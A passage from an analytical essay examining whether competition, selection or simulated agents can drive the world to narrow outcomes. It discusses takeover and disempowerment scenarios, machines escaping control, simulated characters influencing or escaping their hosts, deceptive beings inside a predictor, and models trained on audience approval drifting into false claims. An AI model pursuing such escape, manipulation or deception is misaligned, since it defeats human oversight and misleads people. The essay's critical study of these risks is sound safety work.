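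Groups of models can also settle on a convention without a leader. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, paired models at random and had each choose a name from a list. A pair gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't. Each model had a record of only its own recent rounds, yet whole groups settled on one name. The interaction concentrated the groups' choices and also steered them toward particular names, since some names won more often than others, even where a single model had shown no preference among them at first.

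Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) describes conversations between two copies of its model Claude that had been given almost no instructions. In 90 to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. Later they usually moved on to effusive thanks and spiritual or poetic language, and sometimes ended in near silence. Anthropic had not intentionally trained the model to do this.

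Two copies of one model share the same habits, so a slight tendency in each may be enough to explain such a drift. If every reply made a theme 10% more prominent than it was in the previous message, thirty replies would make it about 17 times as prominent. On this explanation, the conversation amplifies a bias from training, and a different pair of models might drift toward a different theme.

It is less clear than with daisies that these participants aren't maximisers. A model in the naming game may well compare names by how likely they are to match, which would make it a maximiser over a short list. Its objective would be to match its partner, though, not to make the whole group use one particular name. The copies of Claude could have reached spiritual language through a habit of answering in kind, without either copy aiming at it. But a transcript alone can't rule out that training by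 reward has taught a model to pursue something. Schelling's residents and Harvey's daisies are safer evidence against premise 1 because their rules are fully known.

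## Whether competitive pressure can defeat the participants' own aims

Schelling's families didn't set out to segregate their city, but they didn't mind when it happened. Competition might do worse by leading firms or governments to an outcome that all of them want to avoid. The AI researcher Andrew Critch described how this could happen in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his stories, humanity dies out without any single person or machine causing it.

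Critch calls what goes wrong a *robust agent-agnostic process*. His simplest example is a harmless one, a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and she catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead or follow at different times without changing where the group ends up. This is a form of steering that withstands disturbances, including the replacement of one participant by another.

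The example is slightly misleading, because all the walkers want to reach the restaurant. If we replaced them with people who had just eaten, they would probably go somewhere else. The outcome depends on what the participants want, though not on who plays which part. Critch's claim about AI is bolder. He thinks some processes would reach the same end even if people aligned or shut down particular AI systems or companies. (An AI system is *aligned* with someone if it tries to do what that person wants.)

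### The production web

Critch's main story goes roughly like this:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language with planning. Technology companies use it to build software that recommends more profitable business decisions, and managers find that it can do nearly all of their work.
2. The software spreads through almost every industry. Companies that don't use it heavily fall behind, which puts pressure on the rest.
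3. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another. Between them they cover materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing, so they can run without anything from outside. This is the "production web". Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all of their workers, who receive generous retirement packages.
4. Goods become cheap and plentiful. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose track of what they are doing. Nobody can easily bring a legal case against them, because competition law looks at whether consumers are better off.
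5. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the companies' facilities are well defended and people depend on them.
6. The companies use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

Critch then changes the details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks keep up by automating themselves, and countries with strict rules must relax them or decline as business moves elsewhere. In the fastest version, factories that build factories appear after little more than a year. Each factory builds five more a day, so one would become about 60 million in ten days if no resources ran out.

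Critch's stories all end the same way, which he attributes to competitive pressure that keeps removing slower ways of producing things, whichever jobs go first. But he wrote all the versions, so their agreement shows what he means by robustness and is not evidence that the real economy would behave this way. Critch says that if readers find the stories easy to imagine, it is probably because the market forces in them seem realistic.

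### Whether aligned firms would still serve their owners

In the discussion that followed, Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, objected that the story leaves out its most important step. A company whose AI was aligned with its shareholders, he argued, would also automate, trade and produce as efficiently as it could, but it would then use the proceeds for the shareholders, who need to eat and breathe. Competition explains why companies invest so much, but not what they do with the returns. If oxygen were running out, an aligned system would work hard to secure some, and an aligned chief executive would tell the board what was happening.

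Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees and can gradually be lost. At first, the automated chief executive meets the board regularly so that the members can correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to hold fewer, even after it warns that its decisions will suit the members less well. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting meetings, but they fail to reach an agreement. The boards are in a prisoner's dilemma and, unlike the organisms that inherit defection, they can foresee the result.

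Christiano answered that a system which keeps its owners content with each decision while drifting further from what they want is a standard example of misalignment. If so, better alignment would prevent the disaster, and the story is not really about competition. This part of the dispute is mostly about the word "misalignment", since both men think that the drift would be a disaster and that competition could tempt boards to accept it.

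More importantly, they also disagree about how much of their share of wealth owners lose by continuing to serve people. Suppose most owners save 99% of their income and you save only 95%, because you spend some on human needs. Christiano estimated that your share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If each fortune grows in proportion to the share of income saved, your share of the world's wealth would fall by only about a third. The economy would have to grow more than 10⁴⁹-fold before your share fell to a hundredth of its original size. This is compatible with Blume and Easley's result that the less patient trader eventually loses everything, because the loss can take a very long time.

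Critch accepted that the long-run cost of supporting people is tiny. He worried about the early years, when a company that stops to consult people may lose to one that doesn't. Christiano's figures don't settle this, because they treat human values as an expense, not a delay. If consulting people cuts a company's growth from 30% a year to 20%, then after ten years it will be less than half the size of a rival that started at the same size but consulted no one, and after thirty years about a tenth. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether human oversight is more like a small expense or a continuing reduction in growth, and neither man had measurements.

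Christiano also asked why people who care only about production should gain influence faster than people who care about human welfare and invest just as shrewdly. Critch suggested that the production-minded parts of rival countries would cooperate easily because they share a simple aim. Christiano doubted this because an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would do worse than one that sold them, so selection would work against this kind of cooperation.

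Another participant thought that governments would step in. A few countries control most of the world's wealth and nearly all military power, and they have regulated companies over much smaller dangers than extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, their leaders would also know that they would die along with everyone else. Critch still put the chance of a fatal race between two or more cultures this century at 10% or more, compared with about 3% for a takeover by a single system. These are personal judgements, but they show that he considered the story a serious risk rather than a forecast.

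### Whether the firms are maximisers

The companies in the production web may well be maximisers, so the story may not contradict premise 1, even though the world in it reaches a very narrow outcome that nobody sought. Software that recommends the most profitable decision presumably compares decisions by profit, as the planning baker compared prices. Critch says that the companies' objective "could loosely be described as" maximising production, but that their true objectives are opaque networks of parameters left over from training. The story leaves open whether such a company scores its plans by some learned standard that nobody can put into words, which would make it a maximiser in the strict sense, or just follows habits that were once profitable.

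A defender of premise 1 can therefore accept the whole story and say that maximisers drove the world to its end. But none of the companies aims at a planet without people, so we could not work out where the world was going by listing what each one wants. Anyone who relies on premise 1 to find dangers by looking for a maximiser with a dangerous goal would miss this one.

This example would refute premise 1 only if the companies followed fixed rules. Alchian's argument suggests that companies that happened to hand more decisions to software would still grow at the expense of the others, even if no one had compared the two policies. The usual conditions for steering would also have to hold, including that the advantage of automation doesn't reverse once nearly every company has automated. It might reverse if the companies had laid off most of the people who buy their products.

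### Machines that maintain themselves

In the production web, the machines' owners lose control of them. In a more radical argument, which Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen call *substrate-needs convergence*, the machines would lose control of themselves. A substrate is the material something is made of. The argument concerns machinery that has become fully self-sufficient and can run its own mines, chemical plants and chip factories.

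*The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen's short statement of the argument, starts from the fact that parts wear out. A self-sufficient system has to keep replacing them, and the parts change as it learns new code and builds new hardware. Some parts will happen to affect their surroundings in ways that lead to more parts like them, and these will become more common. No part needs to have this as a goal. Over time, the surroundings come to suit machines, whatever goals the system had at the start. But machines and people need different conditions. Chipmakers have to melt silicon at more than 1,400 °C, for example, whereas people need to stay near room temperature.

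Will Petillo sets out the steps in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* without saying whether he believes them:

- No system can sense, model and control everything around it.
- Machinery that repairs, improves or copies itself will therefore have effects that it can't foresee.
- Some of these effects will make parts of the system more inclined to grow than it intended.
- Selection favours those parts over the ones that serve the original goals.
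- Preventing this would take more control than any system can have.
- Parts that serve their own needs most efficiently will therefore gradually replace the others.
- Machines and living things need incompatible conditions.
- Self-sustaining machines will outcompete living things.

The conclusion is that such a system will eventually destroy all biological life. If the argument is sound, premise 1 is false on the scale of a planet. Even a maximiser that ruled the Earth would fail to achieve its goals because of selection among its own parts.

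The claims about limited foresight are easy to accept, because a system that changes the whole world will surely have some effects it didn't expect, and a few of them may favour growth. Both sides in the discussion of Petillo's summary see the claim about control as the crux.

**Error correction.** Imperfect control can still stop a variant from spreading. Suppose one kind of part causes 10% more copies of itself in each round of replacement, and inspectors find and scrap a tenth of those copies. Its numbers then change by a factor of 0.99 (1.1 × 0.9) each round, so it slowly disappears. Inspection can be far more reliable for software. A common type of *checksum*, a number computed from a file to show whether it has changed, would miss a random alteration about once in 10⁷⁷ cases. One critic of Ellen's statement proposed that many copies of a system could keep checking one another and switch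 off any that had changed.

Ellen reasonably replies that inspection leaves behind the variants inspectors can't detect. With the same 10% advantage, a variant that starts as one part in a billion and escapes all inspection would make up half the population after about 220 rounds. Checksums also don't help with changes the system makes on purpose, such as learning, or with old parts that do something new when connected differently. But the argument requires that such variants exist, grow and stay hidden even after they have changed the world around them, and a variant that turned farmland into factories, for example, would be hard to overlook.

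Petillo supports the claim about control by comparing a gas, in which the motions of molecules average out, with three bodies orbiting one another, whose paths soon become unpredictable because small errors grow. A world like the three bodies would be impossible to simulate far ahead, but it might still be possible to control, because a controller can keep measuring and correcting. Navigators do this with spacecraft, and a thermostat does it without forecasting anything.

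Critics also pointed out that engineers already run complicated systems with very few failures. A defender answered with the Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight despite the closer scrutiny that followed two earlier crashes. The case shows that small mistakes can combine into an accident, but the argument depends on mistakes that multiply, and one badly fitted door doesn't cause factories to make more.

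When a reader asked for the proof that control must fail, a defender of the argument replied that the proof used unfamiliar reasoning and would take long conversations to explain. This is the argument's strongest claim, and it has little support until somebody publishes a proof that others can check.

Petillo argues that selection could act even on a single system in charge of the whole planet, because the system is itself a population of parts. Cancers spread in this way among the cells of a body that has no rival. This answers the simple objection that selection can't act on a system without competitors. But most machine parts don't copy themselves as cancer cells do. Factories don't make more of a bolt that holds unusually well unless something notices and orders more. If one central design determines how many of each part the factories make, a part's success has no effect on its numbers,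 and there is no selection for growth. The argument therefore applies best to a system whose parts can influence their own production, and a careful designer could try to avoid building one.

Human culture can resist selection for a few generations. Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?* that birth rates have fallen in one country after another as people have become richer, although larger families would leave more descendants. This doesn't show that culture could resist selection for ever, and a machine population might pass through its generations much faster.

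Critics of Ellen suggest that a system that saw the danger could rebuild itself from biological materials, keep its factories on other planets or shut itself down. He replies that a system made of living tissue would no longer be the artificial kind he is talking about, and that the other suggestions depend on the system staying aligned long enough to act. He concedes quite a lot with the first reply, because it means a sufficiently capable system might have a way out.

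Speed also matters, because slower change would leave more time to notice the problem and correct it. Ellen reports Landry's estimate that machinery of this kind would destroy the world's ecosystems in less than 500 years. Landry gives reasons to expect fast change, such as machines' ability to replace hardware within days or months, but doesn't support the estimate with a calculation.

The claim that machines and living things need incompatible conditions also seems too strong. People already live and work near furnaces that melt silicon, because the heat stays inside. Incompatible conditions would rule out living things only if machines kept expanding until they left no room for anything else. *Lenses of Control*, a follow-up to Petillo's summary, treats growth as the state the system tends towards. Petillo asks sceptics to explain why any part of the living world would stay off limits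 for ever. The question is fair, but anyone who claims that safety is impossible has to show that nothing could protect those parts, and the argument hasn't shown this.

### Wolves and dogs

Much of this depends on what determines which machines get copied, an issue on which the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich disagree with the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks. According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection because they vary, some do better than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, so Hendrycks expected competition between companies and countries to produce AI systems that deceive people and seek power.

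Boudry and Friederich accept that Lewontin's conditions will probably hold for AI systems, but point out that they hold for dogs too. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from having puppies. An animal is usually defined as domestic if people control its reproduction. AI systems were still domestic by that standard when Boudry and Friederich wrote, because people chose which systems to develop and release, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself in the wild.

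They also describe other ways AI's evolution differs from that of wild animals. Companies borrow ideas from one another, so a system can descend from several lineages. Engineers can redesign a system from scratch, while biological evolution mostly works through small changes. The most important difference is that selectors with foresight choose what to keep.

Domestic animals aren't necessarily safe. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army may want lethal machines. Breeders also make mistakes, and crops have turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI developers understand their systems about as poorly as breeders once understood heredity, but they deny that this ignorance would by itself favour selfishness.

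Competition between AI developers is a harder problem for Boudry and Friederich, because a company that selects for safety may lose to one that selects for profit. They answer with aviation, which became safer while airlines competed. Passengers cared about safety, regulators demanded it, and Pan Am went bankrupt partly because of the legal costs of the Lockerbie bombing. Nuclear power also became safer. These examples show that competition doesn't always make products less safe. But airline customers could respond to a crash because they could see it and knew which airline to blame. Customers may never learn that an AI system misled them, so its developer may not lose business.

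A clever system might also behave well during selection to survive it. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would already have to be selfish to do this, so the possibility can't explain how selfishness arises. They are right about origins, but a little selfishness that arose in some other way could then spread if selection failed to detect it, which is the same worry Ellen raises about inspection. Boudry and Friederich reply that nobody has given a compelling reason to expect selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

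They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become very dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power and money. The disagreement is therefore about how likely this is. Only feral systems would provide a clean counterexample to premise 1, because if people choose which systems to keep, those people may be maximisers, like the pigeon breeder.

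### Models that compete for an audience

An audience can also select for traits without noticing what they are. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* by training language models to win customers, votes and attention. The title comes from an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about systems that nobody manages to leave even though everyone hates them.

El and Zou used two fairly small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A model wrote two sales pitches for the same product, two campaign statements for the same candidate or two posts about the same news story. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of twenty people with different biographies, each of whom picked the message they preferred. They then trained the writing model on the messages that most of the audience had chosen. In a second version, which they call text feedback, the writing model also learned to predict what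 the audience thought of each message. Each task had 1,024 products, candidates or stories for training and another 1,024 for testing.

The instructions told the models to stay truthful. El and Zou had GPT-4o compare each message with the original description, biography or article and flag false or misleading claims. These are the results with text feedback:

| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained self | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
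|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In five of the six rows, the model became more successful and less truthful. One trained model told customers that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Nobody had asked for false claims, but they became more common because the audience tended to prefer messages that contained them or were written in a similar style.

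The changes in the sales task are too small to be strong evidence. Llama's rise from 2.3% to 2.6% is about three more pitches out of 1,024. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different ways of training Llama. Qwen's posts are much stronger evidence, because the number flagged rose from about 17 to about 49. But Llama's posts became more truthful as they became more popular.

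The results also depend on the audience. When El and Zou described the audience members by age, income and education instead of by biography, the models still learned to win. Misleading sales pitches became 18% more common on average, and populist language, which El and Zou also count as harmful, rose by 19%. But false claims in the election task didn't increase on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media fell slightly.

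Only one check of whether the gains carried over involved real people. Asked which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy, they chose the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%), close to the simulated result. But they didn't receive the product, so they couldn't find out that the case wasn't silicone, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish invented claims. The experiment shows that selection by an audience can work against an instruction to be truthful, at least for a while. It doesn't show narrowing, because more than nine in ten messages still passed the test for false claims after training.

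### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply the idea of competitive pressure to whole societies. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because economies and states can't function without people's work. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending in the economy. They can spend mainly because they are paid to work, and about 60% of national income goes to labour.

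If AI does most of the work more cheaply, this second link breaks, even if no AI system plots against anyone. Companies that insist on human decisions fall behind. Young people have less reason to learn skills that machines are about to acquire, which makes the machines more necessary. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies can also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, so politics may not be able to correct what happens in the economy.

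Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people stay rich but lose influence. If the economy grew tenfold and people's share of it fell to a fifth, they would be twice as rich while machines controlled the other four-fifths. In the worse one, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and many people can't afford to live.

Christiano's objection to the production web applies here too. If each AI system served its owner, the owners would receive the profits and could spend them as they liked. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might still benefit from owning capital or from redistribution, but they think AI systems would work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee them closely. Even if close oversight were possible, most people could lose their influence to a minority of owners because they own little capital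 themselves. That would be a more familiar kind of disaster, and aligning each system with its owner would not prevent it.

Later writers have begun to treat the idea as a standard type of risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. It traces one path in which capable AI comes into widespread use and people lose their jobs and can't pay for basic needs. Because there is no single agent to restrain, it concludes that much of the remedy must come later on that path, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

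*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind, including those of Kulveit and colleagues and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. Progress could be interrupted because chip factories and power stations need orderly societies and huge investments, and millions of people who had lost their incomes might vote, strike or riot against the technology before AI could operate without them. In that case, the advantage of replacing people would shrink or reverse as more companies did it, and the process might stall partway. Kulveit and colleagues expect the companies' growing influence over politics and culture to weaken such resistance. Whether the resistance or the companies' influence would be stronger is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from country to country.

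The outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear is narrow only in how much influence people have, and it leaves almost everything else open. Reaching it wouldn't require a maximiser, since a machine can replace a worker because it is cheaper, even if it doesn't compare anything. But they also expect AI systems to be better than people at pursuing whatever the economy rewards, so maximisers might well take part.

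## Whether a simulated maximiser must escape its host

The AI systems that Kulveit and colleagues worry about act directly on the economy. But a maximiser that exists only as a character in a simulation has no money or machine of its own, so it may seem harmless until it escapes. Premise 2 makes this impression a rule by stating that such a maximiser can drive the outside world only by escaping from its host.

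People who say that a simulated maximiser must escape its host may mean that it can't affect anything outside until it does, or that its goal would drive it to try. These claims are independent. A prisoner who runs a business by letter affects the world without leaving his cell, whether or not he wants to leave. Premise 2 makes only the claim about effects, but anyone who has to guard a host also needs to know whether the maximiser would try to escape.

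### What a character can do from inside

Suppose the general in the computer game also wants a real ministry, outside the game, to hold 1,000 tonnes of grain. What he can do about it depends on what happens to the game's output.

In one version, the game runs on a machine with no screen and no network connection, and nobody ever reads what it computes. The general can draw up excellent plans, but the ministry will hold the same amount of grain whatever he decides. The machine still warms the room, and it may use slightly more electricity when he thinks harder, but this brings in no grain unless somebody responds to it. Premise 2 is true here, because the general would have to get out to fill the granary, and a well-sealed machine may give him no way to do so. But even Chalmers's rules for a leakproof simulation allowed people to watch, and nobody has much reason to build a machine they can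 learn nothing from.

In another version, officials read the general's orders and act on them. The ministry starts with no grain, and the general writes a single plan to buy 100 tonnes a week for ten weeks. If a fire destroys 300 tonnes during those weeks, the ministry ends with 700. He has affected the world without steering it, because nothing in the plan corrects for the fire.

Now suppose the officials type in the size of the stock every week and ask the general what to buy. He can make up the loss with later orders, so the stock reaches 1,000 tonnes despite the fire. The officials don't have to obey him fully. If he asks for the whole shortfall every week and they buy half of it, the shortfall halves each week and falls from 1,000 tonnes to about one after ten weeks. The general is then steering the stock, although he is still a character in a game. His power ends if the officials stop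 reading his orders, but a human adviser also loses power if the minister stops listening.

A defender of premise 2 might reply that the general has escaped, since the general now controls the ministry's grain budget. If so, the premise is true by definition and no longer offers much reassurance. A host could let a maximiser escape just by answering questions as usual, and a guard watching for programs leaving the machine would notice nothing.

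People sometimes stretch "escape" to include influencing someone outside the host. Bereska and Gavves (2023) write in *Taming Simulators* that numerous examples show that simulated characters can break out. Their example is a Google dialogue model that convinced its human operator it was sentient, aroused his sympathy and asked for help in getting out. Google put the operator, an engineer, on leave after he said that the chatbot had become sentient. The case is good evidence that text can influence a person, but the character did this without leaving its host.

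In the last version, the computer runs whatever the general writes as a program, without anyone reading it. This makes escape easier, since he could write a program that starts a copy of him on another machine. He would also have less need to escape, because a few lines of code that check the stock every morning and order whatever is missing would keep the granary full, even after the game had ended. That program works like a thermostat and compares no options. The general would have driven the world into a narrow outcome without escaping, by leaving a simple controller behind.

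*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (Marks, 2024) offers a notation that helps separate these cases. It builds on *Cartesian frames*, which are tables with a row for each action an agent could take, a column for each state its environment could be in, and the resulting world in each cell. An agent can *ensure* a property if every world in some row has that property, and it *controls* the property if it can also ensure the opposite. Marks extends the table to many agents and adds *manageability*, which requires only that the agent can bring about the property with at least a stated probability, given how the others behave.

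The sealed general controls nothing about the grain, because the grain is the same in every row of his table. If officials carry out an order nine times in ten, he still doesn't control the stock, since there is a column in which they refuse, but he can manage it at any threshold up to 90%. Premise 2 is therefore plausible for the second version if driving requires control, and false if managing is enough. Steering doesn't require certainty, since a ball in a valley counts as steered towards the bottom even though somebody could carry it off.

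### Predictions as an outlet

In 2016, Christiano described a much stranger way for a simulated maximiser to escape. The host in his argument is a prediction method that considers every possible program, and nobody has to put agents into it.

The method relies on the *Solomonoff prior*, or universal prior, which assigns a probability to every string of symbols. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a step-by-step account of the argument, describes how these probabilities are defined. Each program that runs without input and prints a string gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. A string's probability is proportional to the total weight of the programs that print it. To predict what follows 0101, we compare the total for 01010 with the total for 01011. No computer can calculate the prior exactly, because some programs run for ever and there is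 no general way to tell which.

A program's weight depends only on its length, not on how long it takes to run. A program that simulates a whole universe from its first moment may be shorter than one that describes a single room, because the universe may start simply and follow simple laws.

The shortest way to get an answer may also involve something with its own purposes. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* illustrates how the shortest way can be indirect, using an invented version of Python in which programmers have to type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write nearly any long program in this language is to put ordinary Python code in quotation marks and tell the computer to run it. If the new language had a safety feature that ordinary Python lacks, the quoted program would bypass it.

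The argument then goes roughly like this:

1. Somebody uses the prior to make an important prediction.
2. Some of the short programs simulate simple universes in which beings with goals evolve.
3. Some of these beings discover that their physics is simple. They conclude that their universe has a large weight in the prior, and that people elsewhere may be using it.
4. They work out which part of their universe a program would probably read its output from, and take control of that part.
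5. They make the output match the data that the user has already seen, so their program keeps its weight while many others lose theirs.
6. When the important prediction comes, they output whatever will lead the user to act as they want.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a situation where this could matter. People use the prior to predict what a person in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. If they act on the prediction, whoever controls it influences what they do.

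An honest program might not always outweigh the beings' universe, because that universe may take few bytes to specify. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* roughly estimates the number using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. It allows about 4 bytes for the rule, 8 for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and 2 for choosing which cell to read. Even 1,000 bytes would be very little compared with the million or so bytes of data that identify the user's situation. But the 8 bytes are a guess, since nobody has found a pattern that small that leads to intelligence.

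The beings also gain by concentrating on people who use the prior for something important. An honest program has to specify which data, out of everything in the universe, the user is trying to predict. If the beings care about only one universe in a million to a billion, and one decision in a thousand, they can give their targets a billion to a trillion times as much weight, which makes up for 30 to 40 bits of extra length.

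The beings stay where they are and influence people only through a prediction, although *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, a later and more vivid thread retelling the argument, describes this as an attempt to escape from a simulation. They might use that influence to get somebody to write a program that brings them into existence here, which would be a real escape, but they could have other aims. If the argument works, premise 2 is false even for a host that was only supposed to predict.

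How well the beings could steer is less clear. In the retelling, they never learn whether their actions had any effect, so they can't correct for surprises as the general does with his weekly reports. They have to foresee each surprise by simulating the user's world.

The most detailed objection, also from the thread, is that the beings can't know where their universe's output comes from. Suppose they have worked out everything about the machine that runs them except its 80 output instructions, each of which might write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. That leaves 3⁸⁰ possibilities, or about 10³⁸, and intelligence doesn't help the beings choose among them, because nothing they can observe makes one more likely than another.

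The reply is that they don't need to guess correctly. They can ignore outputs that nobody could control and send their message through many others at once, for example by arranging star-sized clumps of matter or releasing enormous amounts of energy. An honest program also has to specify where its data is, perhaps in the magnetisation of one part of a hard drive on one planet, which takes many extra instructions. The dispute therefore depends on whether a short program is more likely to pick out a deliberate signal or an ordinary camera. The reply is right about what to compare, but neither side calculates the program lengths.

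The objector also doubts that sensible beings would try. To keep the penalty small, the retelling suggests that they might try with a probability of only 1%, which gives their program a penalty of a little under 7 bits. The objector answers that rational agents don't act on wild guesses. Given a choice between a certain reward of 0.9 and an even chance of 0 or 1, they don't toss a coin and then act as though they knew the result. According to the defence, tossing a coin is only one of their possible strategies, and beings who look for the best strategy will do at least as well.

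*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* considers other objections:

- **A program that predicts well and then cheats seems longer than one that just predicts well.** But nobody has to write the cheating into the program. It results from the goals of beings who evolve there.
- **Civilisations with opposite aims might cancel one another out.** If a hundred of them were equally powerful, however, each could try with a probability of 1% and leave the rest to the others.
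- **Simulating other people's universes would use up resources that the beings could enjoy at home.** This cost might be small for a universe with a lot of computing power, but nobody knows how common such universes are.

Limits on computing power matter more if we replace the ideal prior with something a real machine could run. A participant in the discussion at *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* says the argument then needs a gap between the computing power it takes to use the prior and the power it takes to understand it well enough to control it. If a machine can barely run a simulated civilisation, that civilisation may not have enough capacity to model the machine's owner. Another participant replies that such gaps are very common, because methods of solving the same problem can differ enormously in efficiency. That is true in general, but it doesn't show that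 an efficient method exists for this problem.

We can't learn much about real predictors from the argument, because it depends on too many uncertain steps. The case of the general and his officials refutes premise 2 with far fewer assumptions. The universal prior adds the possibility that agents are at work inside a predictor that nobody thought of as a simulation.

### Whether it would try

A character who could influence the world from inside might still prefer to leave. That depends partly on what he wants.

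If the general cares only about winning his simulated war, the world outside the game matters to him only when the machine might stop before the war ends or lacks the power to simulate his plans properly. Marks thinks that simulated optimisers may try to raise the complexity of what their simulator can run, or get more of its capacity, because extra capacity helps with almost any goal. Marks calls this probable but gives no proof. The optimisers could pursue either aim without leaving the host.

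If the general cares about the real granary, he has to compare escape with his other options. Suppose he expects to achieve 70% of what he wants by giving ordinary answers. An escape attempt would get him everything if it worked and nothing if it failed, because the owner would then delete the game. So he should try only if he thinks it has more than a 70% chance of success. But if the owner plans to delete the game tomorrow anyway, staying gets him nothing, and any chance of success is worth taking.

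If the simulated general wants his host to keep running, he has reason to protect the machine and please its owner. A copy of himself elsewhere would be useful only if it could help keep the original machine running. If he wanted to keep existing himself, he would value the copy as insurance against the machine's failure.

The general can't plan an escape from the game unless he also knows that he is a character in it. The beings in Christiano's argument infer this from their physics, and Chalmers wanted to keep the inhabitants of his simulation from finding out.

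Janus describes a language model as a simulator of characters, and argues that the simulator has no motive to make future text easier to predict or to prevent a shutdown, whatever its characters want. A pure text predictor trains on text that people have written and never on its own output, so training doesn't reward it for doing either.

An early objection was that this shouldn't reassure us, because an agent inside the model can treat both the model and the world beyond it as its environment and try to manipulate them. It might behave deceptively so that the model keeps simulating it, or seek power outside the model. The objector accepted that the extra barrier might make this less likely to succeed, but wouldn't count on it. Influencing the model's output looked easier than using that output to get the desired result in the world, which any misaligned AI has to do anyway.

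Janus and the objector could both be right, since one describes the simulator and the other a character. But the objection underestimates how much a character depends on an indifferent simulator. A person's environment leaves him to choose his own next move, whereas a text predictor produces the character's moves as well as what happens around him. If each page carries a 1% chance that the scene will change and the schemer will vanish, a plan that takes 100 pages has only about a 37% chance of lasting that long. (Characters may also compete with one another for the text, which could favour schemers or remove them.)

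### Whether anyone could check first

The owner of a host might want proof that a character is safe before running it. Marks argues that inspecting the character's design can't provide that proof.

Marks treats simulating an optimiser as a way of creating one, and adapts a result by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff about agents that build other agents. Suppose a new agent acts only when it can prove that the action serves the goal it shares with its builder. To trust the agent on that basis, the builder has to believe that whatever the agent can prove is true. If both reason from the same axioms, the builder would have to prove that its own reasoning is sound. Löb's theorem implies that no consistent system of the usual kind can prove its own soundness.

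The result is narrower than Marks suggests. A system with stronger axioms can often prove that a weaker one is sound, so the theorem doesn't prevent a stronger checker from verifying a weaker character. The theorem rules out one kind of proof but leaves open whether the character is safe. It also applies to anyone who builds an agent, simulated or not, so the model of simulators that takes up much of the paper contributes little to the result.

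Marks proposes *partial simulation extrapolation* as a substitute for proof. A small simulator, too weak to run anything dangerous, tries out a prompt, and an evaluator inside it then decides whether the full simulator may run the same prompt. Marks admits that the small simulation may be a poor guide to the large one, because abilities can change abruptly as simulations become more complex. The evaluator would also have to consider what people will do with the output. For example, a simulated general who is harmless in both a small game and a large one could still cause a famine if a ministry follows his advice about grain.

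### The loop around the model

In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (Veedrac, 2022), the danger doesn't require a character with a hidden aim. The essay describes a hypothetical text predictor that has better intuition than any person who has ever lived, but no wants and no memory. At each step, it can do only as much thinking as a person could in about ten seconds.

A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model replies with a short program. The program prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

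The user reads the program and decides not to run it. Veedrac then considers what might have happened if the user had run it. The program might have crashed. As printed, it probably would have crashed, because it calls the model by a file name that the model made up and misspells a variable, which would leave the idea out of the request for code. A working version might have placed many orders for paperclips.

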